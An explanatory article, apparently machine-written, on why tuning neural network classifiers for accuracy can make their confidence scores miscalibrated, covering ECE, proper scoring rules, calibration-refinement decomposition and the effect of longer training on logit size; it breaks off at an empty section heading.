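# Why tuning a neural network for higher accuracy can make its confidence scores less trustworthy

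## Confidence scores, calibration and how they are measured

A neural network classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and ordinary mail. It learns to do this from examples that people have already labelled. For each new input it produces an answer and a confidence score, the probability it assigns to a class, usually the one it predicts. Calibration is how closely those scores match how often the answers are right. If a classifier gives a thousand answers at 80% confidence and about 800 are right, its scores are calibrated at that level. If only 650 are right, it is overconfident there, and if 900 are right, it is underconfident.

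Calibration matters wherever someone acts on the score. If a false alarm on a test is four times as bad as a missed case, the best policy is to raise the alarm only when the probability of disease exceeds 4/(4+1), or 0.8. Applying that threshold to the model's scores is only the best policy if 80% of patients who score 0.8 have the disease.

Engineers usually tune a classifier by trying different training settings and keeping the ones that give the highest accuracy, the share of answers that are right. Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the confidence scores, so tuning can raise it while making the scores less trustworthy. Concern about this is fairly recent. In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. In 2017 *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, compared a small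 image network of an old design with a modern 110-layer one. The modern network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the old network's confidence and accuracy nearly matched.

### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier puts out one raw number per class, the logit. Logits can have any size and either sign, so a further step has to turn them into probabilities. With several classes that step is the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

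$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

An image network might give logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for fox. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to 11.21, so the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The network answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.66. Doubling every logit, to 4.0, 2.0 and 0.2, leaves the answer as "cat" but raises the confidence to 0.86. Multiplying all the logits by a positive number never changes which class has the highest probability, but it can move the confidence almost anywhere between an even split and certainty.

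A network with only two classes often has a single logit z, for the class of interest, and uses the sigmoid function instead:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88, and a logit of 4 gives 0.98. (The sigmoid is just the two-class softmax, with z standing for the difference between the two logits.)

The outputs of either formula are positive and add up to one, so they are probabilities in the mathematical sense. But neither formula guarantees that they match how often the network is right, so we need data to check whether, for example, predictions with a score of 0.86 are right 86% of the time.

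### What calibration means

Weather forecasters were the first to deal with calibration. The UK Met Office used to explain on its website that, over a long run of days with an 80% chance of rain, it should rain on about four in five. Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, so one dry day after an 80% forecast doesn't show that the forecasts are miscalibrated. *Classifier Calibration*, a survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), reprints a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten probability bands. In the 40 to 49% band, rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts, or 53%.

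For a classifier, write Ŷ for the predicted class, Y for the true class and P̂ for the confidence score. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

If a model is perfectly calibrated, then among all the inputs that get a confidence of p, a fraction p of the answers are right. A finite test set is not enough to check this directly, because confidence is continuous and hardly any two inputs get exactly the same score. The usual solution is to group similar scores into bins, as in the 1920 table.

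A reliability diagram plots those bins, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. The basic diagram doesn't show how many predictions fall in each bin, so a large gap may be based on only a few cases. Many authors add a histogram underneath to show these counts.

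### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. For n predictions in M bins, with B_m as the set of predictions in bin m,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where acc is the share of right answers in the bin and conf is the average confidence. Here is the calculation for an invented test set of 100 predictions.

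| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Right answers | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 13 (65%) | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 (70%) | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 42 (84%) | 0.11 | 0.055 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.095, or 9.5%. Guo and colleagues, using 15 bins, found ECEs between about 4% and 10% for most of the image and text classifiers they trained.

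ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The first bin in the table is underconfident and the other two are overconfident, yet all three increase the total. The direction can be seen in the diagram, or by comparing average confidence with accuracy over the whole test set (here 83.5% against 76%, so overconfident on balance). Errors can also cancel out within a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have confidence 0.92 and are always right, and the other half have confidence 0.98 and are right 90% of the time. Both halves are off by 0.08, but in opposite directions, so the bin's gap is zero.

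Calibration error also depends on which probability goes into the bins. The definition above uses the probability of the predicted class, but one can instead fix a class, say "spam", and ask whether emails with a spam probability of 0.1 are spam 10% of the time. Both versions are valid, but they can give different results. For the same 30 cases with three classes, Silva Filho and colleagues get 0.2117 for the predicted class, and 0.1873, 0.147 and 0.2017 for classes 1, 2 and 3. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) notes that the choice can also reverse a ranking, with one method of adjusting scores doing better than another on the predicted class but worse class by class.

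The two versions of ECE can give different values even with two classes. Suppose a spam filter gives half its emails a spam probability of 0.1 and the other half 0.9. If 20% of the first group and all of the second are spam, the spam probabilities are too low by 0.1 in both groups, so the ECE on the class "spam" is 0.1. The filter's predicted class is "not spam" for the first group, which is right 80% of the time, and "spam" for the second, which is always right. Every prediction has confidence 0.9, and 90% of all predictions are right, so the ECE on the predicted class is zero. A published ECE is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which version it used, and comparing one version with the other across papers is a mistake.

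### Why a perfectly calibrated model still shows an error

Even a perfectly calibrated model will usually have an ECE above zero. Each bin holds a limited number of predictions, so its accuracy differs from its average confidence by chance, just as 20 tosses of a fair coin usually don't give exactly ten heads. Because ECE takes absolute values, these chance deviations add up across bins instead of cancelling.

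The size of the effect is easy to work out. Take a bin with n predictions, all made with confidence p, by a model that is perfectly calibrated. Each answer is right with probability p, so the share of right answers averages p over many test sets, with a variance of p(1−p)/n. For reasonably large n that share follows a bell curve, and the average distance of a bell curve from its centre is √(2/π), about 0.8, times its standard deviation. So

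$$\text{expected gap} \approx 0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a perfectly calibrated model at a confidence of 0.8, the expected gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.064 in a bin of 25 predictions, 0.032 in a bin of 100 and 0.003 in a bin of 10,000. In the 15 rain forecasts from 1920, rain came 53% of the time where the middle of the band was 45%, a gap of about 0.08. With so few days, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an average gap of about 0.10. On the invented test set, with its three bins of 20, 30 and 50 predictions, a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of about 0.047, half of the 0.095 in the table.

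More bins make this worse, since each one holds fewer predictions. If M bins share n predictions equally, the expected ECE of a calibrated model grows roughly with the square root of M/n. With ten bins and confidences around 0.8, it is about 7% for a test set of 200 and 1% for a test set of 10,000. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the analyst keeps narrowing the bins so that the number of predictions in each stays bounded, a "noise floor" remains however large the test set becomes. (The paper weights bins by width instead of by count, but the mechanism is the same.) *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) similarly finds that the bias in the squared version of ECE fades only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of predictions.

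Using very few bins doesn't solve the problem, because opposite errors can cancel out within a wide bin, as in the spam-filter example. With unlimited data, binning can understate the true error but not overstate it. Noise in limited data pushes the estimate up, so the measured error can be too low or too high, depending on the case. According to *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View* (Kängsepp, Valk and Kull, 2022), researchers usually use 10, 15 or 20 bins, but there is no consensus on the number or on where to put the boundaries.

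In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) studied how large the bias of ECE is for real networks. Nobody knows the true calibration error of a real network, so they built artificial ones whose error they did know. They took the outputs of ten trained image classifiers, fitted one smooth curve to the distribution of confidence scores and another to the relation between confidence and accuracy, and drew thousands of synthetic test sets from those curves. The bias is the average ECE on the synthetic sets minus the true error.

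The gap between measured and true calibration error was largest for perfectly calibrated models and shrank as the true error grew. With 5,000 predictions, the standard ECE of a perfectly calibrated model could still be off by two percentage points. With 200 predictions, a measured ECE of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidence scores were distributed. Roelofs and colleagues also tested how many predictions it takes to detect miscalibration, allowing one false alarm in twenty. Detecting a true error of 2% took more than 10,000 predictions, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% could be detected reliably.

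The best number of bins rose with the size of the test set. Bins with equal numbers of predictions gave less bias than the more common equal-width bins, because modern networks make most of their predictions with very high confidence. Equal-width bins therefore put nearly all predictions in the top bin and leave the lower ones almost empty.

Roelofs and colleagues calculated these figures by squaring the gaps, averaging them and taking the root, whereas ordinary ECE averages the plain gaps. On the same bins the squared version is never smaller, so for a perfectly calibrated model ordinary ECE has a somewhat smaller bias than they report. The pattern still holds for ordinary ECE, though. When two models are compared on the same test set, noise inflates the ECE of the better-calibrated model more, so the measured difference tends to understate the true difference. With only a few hundred cases,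 a difference of two or three points in either direction may be due to noise alone.

### Log loss, the Brier score and proper losses

Some measures avoid bins altogether by scoring each prediction separately and averaging. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i(y_i)$$

Log loss is 0.11 when the model gives the true class a probability of 0.9, 0.69 when it gives 0.5, and 4.6 when it gives 0.01. The loss has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. Most classifiers also minimise log loss during training, where it is called cross-entropy.

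The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, counting 1 for what happened and 0 for what did not. With two classes it is enough to look at one of them, and the score for a single case is (p − y)². A confident mistake at 0.99 costs 0.98, hardly more than a mistake at 0.95, which costs 0.90. (Brier's original version adds up the squares over all classes and runs from 0 to 2.)

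Both belong to the family of proper losses. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by issuing the true distribution, and strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. For the Brier score a line of algebra shows why. If the event happens with probability q and the forecaster says s, the expected score is

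$$q(1-s)^2 + (1-q)s^2 = (s-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term does not depend on s, and the first is zero only when s equals q. The example below compares different confidence scores for a model that is right 80% of the time.

| Stated confidence | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.18 |

Log loss and the Brier score are both lowest at the calibrated confidence of 0.80. Log loss is higher for the overconfident 0.95 than for the underconfident 0.60, while the Brier score is higher for 0.60.

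ECE is not a proper loss. It penalizes only miscalibration, whereas a proper loss also penalizes failure to separate the classes. In the standard example, 30% of a clinic's patients have a disease, and a model gives every patient a probability of 0.30. The model is perfectly calibrated, and its ECE for the disease is zero apart from sampling noise, but it is useless for distinguishing ill patients from healthy ones. A second model gives a third of the patients a probability of 0.7 and the rest 0.1, and 70% and 10% of those groups, respectively, are ill. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is lower (0.13 against 0.21), as is its log loss (0.42 against 0.61). Silva Filho and colleagues therefore advise reporting both kinds of measure.

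### How a hyperparameter search picks a winner

A hyperparameter is a setting that someone fixes before training starts, such as the number of epochs (passes over the training data) or the learning rate, which controls the size of the training steps. Training adjusts the network's weights, often millions of them, but not the hyperparameters, so choosing those takes a search.

The engineer first divides the labelled data into a training set, from which the network learns, a validation set for comparing candidates, and a test set that stays untouched until the end. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, Guo and colleagues used 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The engineer then lists candidate values for each setting and trains a separate network with every combination. Three values for the number of epochs, three for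 the learning rate and two for another setting already make 18 combinations. The engineer measures each network's performance on the validation set, using a measure called the selection metric, and chooses the combination with the best result.

The winner's validation result slightly overstates its performance, since part of its lead over the 17 other candidates is luck on those particular images, so the final figure should come from the test set. When data are scarce, cross-validation replaces the fixed validation set. The engineer splits the data into, say, five parts, trains five times with a different part held out each time, and averages the results. The same logic applies within a single training run, when someone saves a copy of the network after every epoch and keeps the one with the best validation result.

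The search usually selects networks by accuracy, though it could use log loss or any other metric. It optimises whatever the metric measures, and the network's other properties can get better or worse. If two of the 18 networks have accuracies of 91.2% and 91.0%, the search selects the first, even if its confidence scores are far worse.

It is possible to adjust the scores afterwards, a step known as recalibration, which leaves the network's weights as they are and uses held-out data (the validation set will do). Platt scaling, for two classes, replaces the probability σ(z) with σ(az + b), and picks the numbers a and b that give the lowest log loss on the held-out data. Temperature scaling is the simplest version for many classes. It divides all the logits by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

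$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Again, the fitted T is the one with the lowest log loss. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, a temperature below 1 raises it, and as T grows the probabilities approach an even split. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the answers and the accuracy stay the same. In the cat example, a temperature of 2 would turn the doubled logits back into the original ones and bring the confidence down from 0.86 to 0.66. Platt scaling can change some answers when b is not zero, because it can move probabilities across the 0.5 threshold.

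## What accuracy does not measure

As the cat example showed, multiplying all the logits by a positive number changes the confidence scores but not the answers. In most networks the last layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant for each class, so tripling those weights and constants triples every logit. Rescaling the last layer of a trained network can therefore produce other networks with the same accuracy but very different confidence scores.

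Suppose a two-class classifier gets 80 of 100 cases right and gives every answer with a confidence of 0.80, which corresponds to a logit of 1.39. The table shows the effect of multiplying all its logits by the same number.

| Multiplier | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 80% | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 80% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 80% | 0.14 | 0.62 |
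| 3.3 | 0.99 | 80% | 0.19 | 0.93 |

The classifier in the last row makes the same 20 mistakes as the one in the second row, but with 99% confidence. Its ECE is 0.19 instead of 0, and its log loss is nearly twice as high. A search that selects by accuracy would rank the two equally.

Unlike accuracy, the log loss that training minimises depends on the scale of the logits. But training minimises it only on the training examples, and the resulting scale depends on settings such as the number of epochs, the strength of the weight penalty and whether the targets are softened. An accuracy search chooses these settings only for their effect on accuracy, so it cannot correct their side effects on the scale of the logits.

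Rescaling can also change decisions. With the alarm threshold of 0.8 from the previous section, a patient with a logit of 0.7 has a score of 0.67, which does not set off the alarm. If the logits double, the same patient's score rises to just over 0.8 and the alarm goes off. Accuracy doesn't help in choosing between these two models, because both scores count as the same answer, "ill".

### Accuracy as a scoring rule

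One can also treat accuracy as a score for probability forecasts. The penalty is 0 if the forecast is on the correct side of 0.5 and 1 if it isn't, and the average penalty is the error rate. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, point out that this score is proper but not strictly proper. If an event has a probability of 0.8, a forecast of 0.8 has the lowest possible expected penalty, 0.2, but so do forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99.

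Some bloggers had called the error rate improper, which Brehmer and Gneiting reject. The distinction matters here, because an improper score can actively reward false confidence. Their example is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. For the same event, a forecast of s has an expected absolute error of

$$0.8(1-s) + 0.2s = 0.8 - 0.6s$$

which is lowest at s = 1. Someone who tuned a classifier on this measure would be rewarding it for claiming certainty. Tuning on accuracy gives no such reward, and no penalty either. So if networks tuned for accuracy turn out overconfident, the explanation has to come from what the winning settings do to the logits, and a different setting could just as well make them underconfident.

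### Calibration error and refinement error

A forecaster has to sort cases into groups that differ in risk and assign each group a probability. A proper loss penalises failures at both tasks, and it splits exactly into one part for each.

The split is older than neural networks. According to Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, the meteorologist Frederick Sanders was apparently the first to publish one, in 1963, for the Brier score. Suppose a forecaster uses J different probabilities and issues the value f_j on N_j of N occasions, and the event follows on a fraction d_j of those. Then

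$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{J} N_j\,(f_j-d_j)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{J} N_j\, d_j(1-d_j)$$

The first sum is the calibration error, the squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. The second is the refinement error. It contains no f_j, so changing the stated probabilities doesn't affect it as long as the same cases still share a probability. It is zero if the event always or never happens within each group of cases that share one.

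The second clinic model from the previous section gave a third of the patients a probability of 0.7 and the rest 0.1, and both numbers were correct. Its calibration error is zero, and its refinement error is ⅓ × 0.21 + ⅔ × 0.09 = 0.13, the whole of its Brier score. Suppose tuning leaves the two groups as they are but moves their scores to 0.9 and 0.02. The refinement error is still 0.13, but the calibration error is now ⅓ × 0.2² + ⅔ × 0.08², or about 0.018, and the Brier score rises to 0.148. Accuracy stays at 83% because each score remains on the same side of 0.5.

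Yates gives an extreme example of forecasts that sort well but have useless labels. A stock analyst forecasts probabilities of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on for days when the Dow Jones average is going to rise, and 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on for all other days. The refinement error is zero because anyone who knows the code can tell the outcome from the forecast, but the forecasts are worthless if taken at face value.

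In 1973 Allan Murphy split the refinement error further, into the variance of the outcome, which nobody controls, minus a term for how far the groups' frequencies differ from the overall frequency. For the clinic this gives 0.21 − 0.08 = 0.13. The variance affects Brier scores, so they can mislead when two forecasters see different cases. In an example from Yates, one diagnostician scores 0.13 and another 0.23, but 10% of the first one's patients have the disease, against 45% of the second's. Always stating that group's overall rate would have scored 0.09 for the first group and about 0.25 for the second, so the second diagnostician is more skilful despite having the worse score. For the same reason, an original and a tuned model should be compared on the same test cases.

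Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended the split to every strictly proper score and any finite number of classes. (DeGroot and Fienberg had already done it for two classes, which Bröcker says he learned only late in writing the paper.) Write f(X) for the model's probabilities on input X, and C for the true frequencies of the classes among all inputs that get those same probabilities. Then

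$$\text{expected loss} = \underbrace{E\bigl[d(f(X),C)\bigr]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{E\bigl[e(C)\bigr]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

Here e(C) is the expected loss of someone who reports C, and d is the extra loss from reporting f(X) instead. For the Brier score, d is the squared gap between C and f(X). For log loss, d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and e is the entropy. The classifier that was right 80% of the time at a confidence of 0.99 had a log loss of 0.93, made up of 0.50 refinement error, the same as for its calibrated twin, and 0.43 calibration error. ECE uses the absolute size of the same gaps as the calibration term, so the two numbers are not interchangeable.

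### What recalibration can and cannot remove

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, proved a result that gives both terms a practical meaning. The refinement error is the loss that remains after the best possible recalibration, and the calibration error is the amount by which recalibration lowers the loss:

$$\text{refinement error} = \min_g\, \text{loss}(g \circ f), \qquad \text{calibration error} = \text{loss}(f) - \min_g\, \text{loss}(g \circ f)$$

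The function g takes the model's probabilities and returns new ones without using the input. All inputs with the same score therefore get the same new score. Because the loss is proper, the best new score for that group is the true frequency within it. Replacing every score with the true frequency brings the calibration term to zero and leaves the refinement term. In the clinic, changing 0.9 back to 0.7 and 0.02 back to 0.1 lowers the Brier score from 0.148 to 0.13, and no other pair of scores for the two groups gives a lower one.

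Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* had already written the calibration term of the Brier score as the score before recalibration minus the score after it. Berta and colleagues extend this to all proper losses and any number of classes. They use it to estimate the two errors without bins, by fitting a recalibration function g and measuring how much the loss falls. *V-ECE* (2026) builds its estimates on the same difference. In practice, g has to come from a small family, such as temperature scaling, because an unrestricted function could memorise the outcomes in a limited sample.

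Recalibration can't separate cases to which the model gave the same score. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) divides the refinement error into information that the model lost in turning the input into a score, and uncertainty that remains even given the whole input. The first clinic model, which gave everyone 0.30, had a Brier score of 0.21. If the patients' data can only be used to tell which of the two risk groups each patient is in, then 0.13 of this is unavoidable and 0.08 is lost information, which would take a better model to recover.

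Accuracy is closer to refinement than to calibration, because accuracy and refinement both depend on how well the model tells the classes apart, and rescaling the logits changes neither. But accuracy is a coarse measure of refinement. Suppose one classifier gives every answer at a confidence of 0.80 and is right 80% of the time, while another gives half its answers at 0.99 and half at 0.61, and is right 99% and 61% of the time in those halves. Both have 80% accuracy and perfect calibration, but the second has a log loss of 0.36 instead of 0.50 because it separates the safe answers from the doubtful ones. Partly for this reason, Berta and colleagues propose choosing models by an estimate of refinement error.

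### Two bell curves

Berta and colleagues also analyse a case simple enough to solve exactly. There are two equally common classes, say ill and healthy patients, and each patient has a list of measurements x. In both classes the measurements follow a multivariate bell curve with the same spread Σ, centred on μ for the ill and on −μ for the healthy. The model is a single layer that multiplies the measurements by weights w, adds the products to get the logit z, and applies the sigmoid.

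A weighted sum of bell-curve measurements follows a bell curve too, so the logits of each class form one. Two numbers describe the pair of curves:

- The norm s is the standard deviation of the logits within a class, with s² = wᵀΣw. It measures the size of the weights, and doubling them doubles it.
- The expertise a is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. It depends only on the direction of the weights. Doubling them doubles both the distance and the standard deviation, and a stays the same.

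The centres are therefore at +as/2 and −as/2. The model misclassifies an ill patient when the logit falls below zero, which is a/2 standard deviations below the centre. The same holds for healthy patients with the signs reversed, so

$$\text{error rate} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{a}{2}\right)$$

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. The norm has dropped out.

To find out what a score is worth, compare the heights of the two curves at a logit of z. Because the classes are equally common, the ratio of the heights gives the odds that the patient is ill. With centres at ±as/2, the ratio works out as e raised to the power az/s, so

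$$P(\text{ill} \mid z) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{a}{s}\,z\right)$$

The model reports a probability of σ(z), which matches the actual probability given z for every patient only if the norm s equals the expertise a. The model is overconfident if s is larger than a and underconfident if s is smaller. Dividing the logits by a temperature of s/a makes the calibration perfect without changing the error rate or the refinement error.

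Suppose the original model has a = 2 and s = 2. Its error rate is Φ(−1), or 15.9%, and it is perfectly calibrated. A search then finds settings with a = 2.56 and s = 5. The error rate drops to Φ(−1.28), or 10.0%, a clear improvement on the selection metric. But a reported confidence of 95% corresponds to a logit of 2.94, and the true probability is σ(2.94 × 2.56/5) = σ(1.51), or about 82%. At a reported 80%, the true probability is 67%, so a clinic that raises the alarm at 80% would now alert for patients whose risk is well below that. Over all patients, the average confidence is 95% and the accuracy is 90%, so the ECE rises from 0 to 0.05.

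### Better accuracy with better or worse calibration

The norm of 5 was arbitrary. The formulas allow any norm with any expertise, and the table shows the same gain in accuracy with four norms.

| Model | Expertise a | Norm s | Error rate | Share right at a reported 95% | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2 | 15.9% | 95% | 0.36 |
| Tuned | 2.56 | 2 | 10.0% | 98% | 0.25 |
| Tuned | 2.56 | 2.56 | 10.0% | 95% | 0.24 |
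| Tuned | 2.56 | 5 | 10.0% | 82% | 0.30 |
| Tuned | 2.56 | 7 | 10.0% | 75% | 0.37 |

If the norm stays at 2 while the expertise rises, the tuned model becomes underconfident, because it has become better at the task but its scores are still those of the weaker model. If the norm rises exactly in step with the expertise, the model stays perfectly calibrated. The model becomes overconfident only when the norm outgrows the expertise.

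Higher accuracy can also improve calibration. An original model with expertise a = 2 and a norm of 3 is overconfident, and the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right 88% of the time. Raising a to 2.56 at the same norm increases this to 92.5%, even though the change doesn't target confidence. Someone who knows only that a search raised accuracy therefore can't tell whether calibration got better or worse.

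A miscalibrated model can have a lower log loss than a calibrated one, as the last column shows. With a norm of 5, the tuned model has a log loss of 0.30, against 0.36 for the perfectly calibrated original. Its loss is made up of 0.24 of refinement error and 0.06 of calibration error, and the calibration error is smaller than the 0.12 improvement in refinement. At a norm of 7, the calibration error is larger than that improvement, so the tuned model has the higher loss. But it still sorts examples better, and recalibration would bring its loss down to 0.24, which the original model can't reach at any temperature.

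Accuracy limits how overconfident a model can be on average. Average confidence can't exceed 100%, so it can't exceed accuracy by more than the error rate. A model with a 10% error rate that is overconfident at every confidence level has an ECE of at most 10%, however large its logits are. This may partly explain why Guo and colleagues found ECEs below 1% on two of their datasets, one of photographed house numbers and one of news articles, where the networks had error rates of only 2% and 3%. They note that the ratio of ECE to error was similar on the other datasets. Underconfidence can be larger, since a two-class model with 90% accuracy could in principle report just over 50% every time. Log loss has no upper limit, because each confident mistake adds more to it as the logits grow.

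The two-bell-curve model is a limited guide to real networks. Their logits need not follow bell curves, and then a single temperature may not remove all of the calibration error. Even within the model, Berta and colleagues note, unequal class sizes or off-centre data call for an added constant as well as a temperature. The bigger limitation is that the formulas leave the norm of the weights free, whereas in practice training determines it, and the same settings that improve the expertise may push the norm up or down. Berta and colleagues also fit logistic regressions to data from the model, using penalties of different strengths, and find that calibration error and refinement error are generally lowest at different strengths. For a deep network, experiments on each setting are needed to find the direction and size of the effect.

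## Training for more epochs and lowering the learning rate

The number of epochs and the learning rate both affect the size of a network's weights, and therefore of its logits. Tuning for accuracy often leads to a longer run than in the original recipe and a learning rate that ends very small. Both changes tend to make the network overconfident, largely because once it classifies its training examples correctly, log loss can only fall further if the logits grow.

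### Log loss on examples that are already right

An example's margin is the logit of its true class minus the highest logit of any other class. If the margin is positive, the network's answer is right. With two classes, an example with margin m has a log loss of log(1 + e^(−m)). The table shows this loss for three margins, along with the loss on a wrong answer given with the same confidence.

| Size of the margin | Confidence | Loss if the answer is right | Loss if the answer is wrong |
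|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 3.049 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 6.0025 |

Moving a correct example from a margin of 1 to a margin of 6 doesn't change the answer, but it removes 99% of the loss. The loss never reaches zero, so if every training example has a positive margin, doubling all the logits lowers the loss on every one of them, and doubling them again lowers it further.

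While the network still gets some training examples wrong, making its logits larger lowers the training loss only up to a certain size. Suppose a network gives every answer with the same confidence and gets 90% of the training set right. Larger logits lower the loss on the 90% and raise it on the other 10%, and the average loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.90, or a margin of 2.2. At 99% training accuracy, the best margin is 4.6. At 100%, there is no best margin, because a larger one always gives a lower loss. The confidence that minimises the training loss therefore rises with accuracy on the training set, which can reach 100% while accuracy on new data stays at 90%.

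As the logits grow, the loss on new data first falls and then rises. If 10% of the test answers are wrong and all answers, right or wrong, have the same confidence, the average test loss is 0.41 at a margin of 1, 0.35 at a margin of 3 and 0.60 at a margin of 6. Going from 3 to 6 lowers the loss by 0.046 on each right answer and raises it by 2.95 on each wrong one, so the average rises whenever more than about 1.5% of the answers are wrong. In real networks the wrong answers usually have smaller margins than the right ones, so the test loss rises less steeply.

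### How fast the weights grow

Each training step changes the weights by an amount proportional to the learning rate and to the slope of the loss. The slope at margin m is 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.27 at a margin of 1 but only 0.0025 at a margin of 6, so the margin grows more slowly as it gets larger. For a single training example, with the input suitably scaled, the margin after t small steps at learning rate η is roughly log(ηt). Reaching a margin of 6 takes 18 to 19 times as many steps as reaching 3, and training ten times as long adds only about 2.3 to the margin.

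Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the same holds for whole datasets, provided that the classifier is linear and some choice of weights gets every training example right. The weights after t steps are then

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t)$$

where ŵ is a fixed vector and the remainder ρ(t) grows much more slowly, if at all. The norm grows without limit, in proportion to log t, and the training loss shrinks like 1/t. Meanwhile the direction of the weights approaches that of ŵ, which separates the two classes with the widest possible margin. It does so very slowly, with a distance that shrinks only about as fast as 1/log t.

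Accuracy can therefore improve while confidence becomes less trustworthy. Long after the training error has reached zero, the direction of the weights keeps changing, which can correct a few more test errors. But the norm of the weights also keeps growing, which makes the network more confident and increases the loss on every remaining error. Soudry and colleagues prove that if the final direction misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss eventually grows at least in proportion to log t, where t is the number of training steps.

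The theorem covers deep networks only in special cases, such as when the last layer trains after the layers below it have stopped changing. To test whether the pattern holds more widely, Soudry and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with a constant learning rate and no penalty on the weights.

| Epoch | Norm of last layer | Training error | Validation error | Validation log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
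| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 100 | 16.5 | 1.2% | 10.4% | 0.55 |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.6% | 11.1% | 0.77 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0% | 8.92% | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The norm doubles, the error falls by more than a quarter, and the log loss more than doubles. If wrong answers account for nearly all of the loss, the average loss per error is about 4 at epoch 50, which corresponds to a probability of about 2% for the true class, and about 13 at epoch 4,000, which corresponds to about two in a million.

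A search over 100, 200 and 400 epochs that selects by accuracy would choose 400 here, gaining 1.3 points of accuracy but with a log loss of 0.77 instead of 0.55. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000, the error changes by only 0.02 points, which could easily be chance, while the loss rises by another 17%. Soudry and colleagues say that the rising loss doesn't mean the model is getting worse, and advise using validation error to decide when to stop training. That is reasonable advice for someone who only needs the model's answers, but it favours the epochs with the largest logits, which is a problem for anyone who uses the confidence scores.

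Longer training doesn't always improve accuracy, though. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies linear classifiers with more input dimensions than training examples, trained on partly random labels. Such a classifier can fit every training label, including the random part. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 dimensions, both the error rate and the log loss on new data rose as the classifier fit those labels. Tuning for accuracy would have stopped training early there, and done little damage to the confidence scores.

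Their theorems also cover calibration, measured as the squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities for each input. With a well-chosen stopping time, this gap shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. If training continues indefinitely, the gap stays above a positive constant and the log loss goes to infinity. The stopping time in the theorem depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice, so the theorem doesn't show how to find it.

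### The CIFAR-100 training curve

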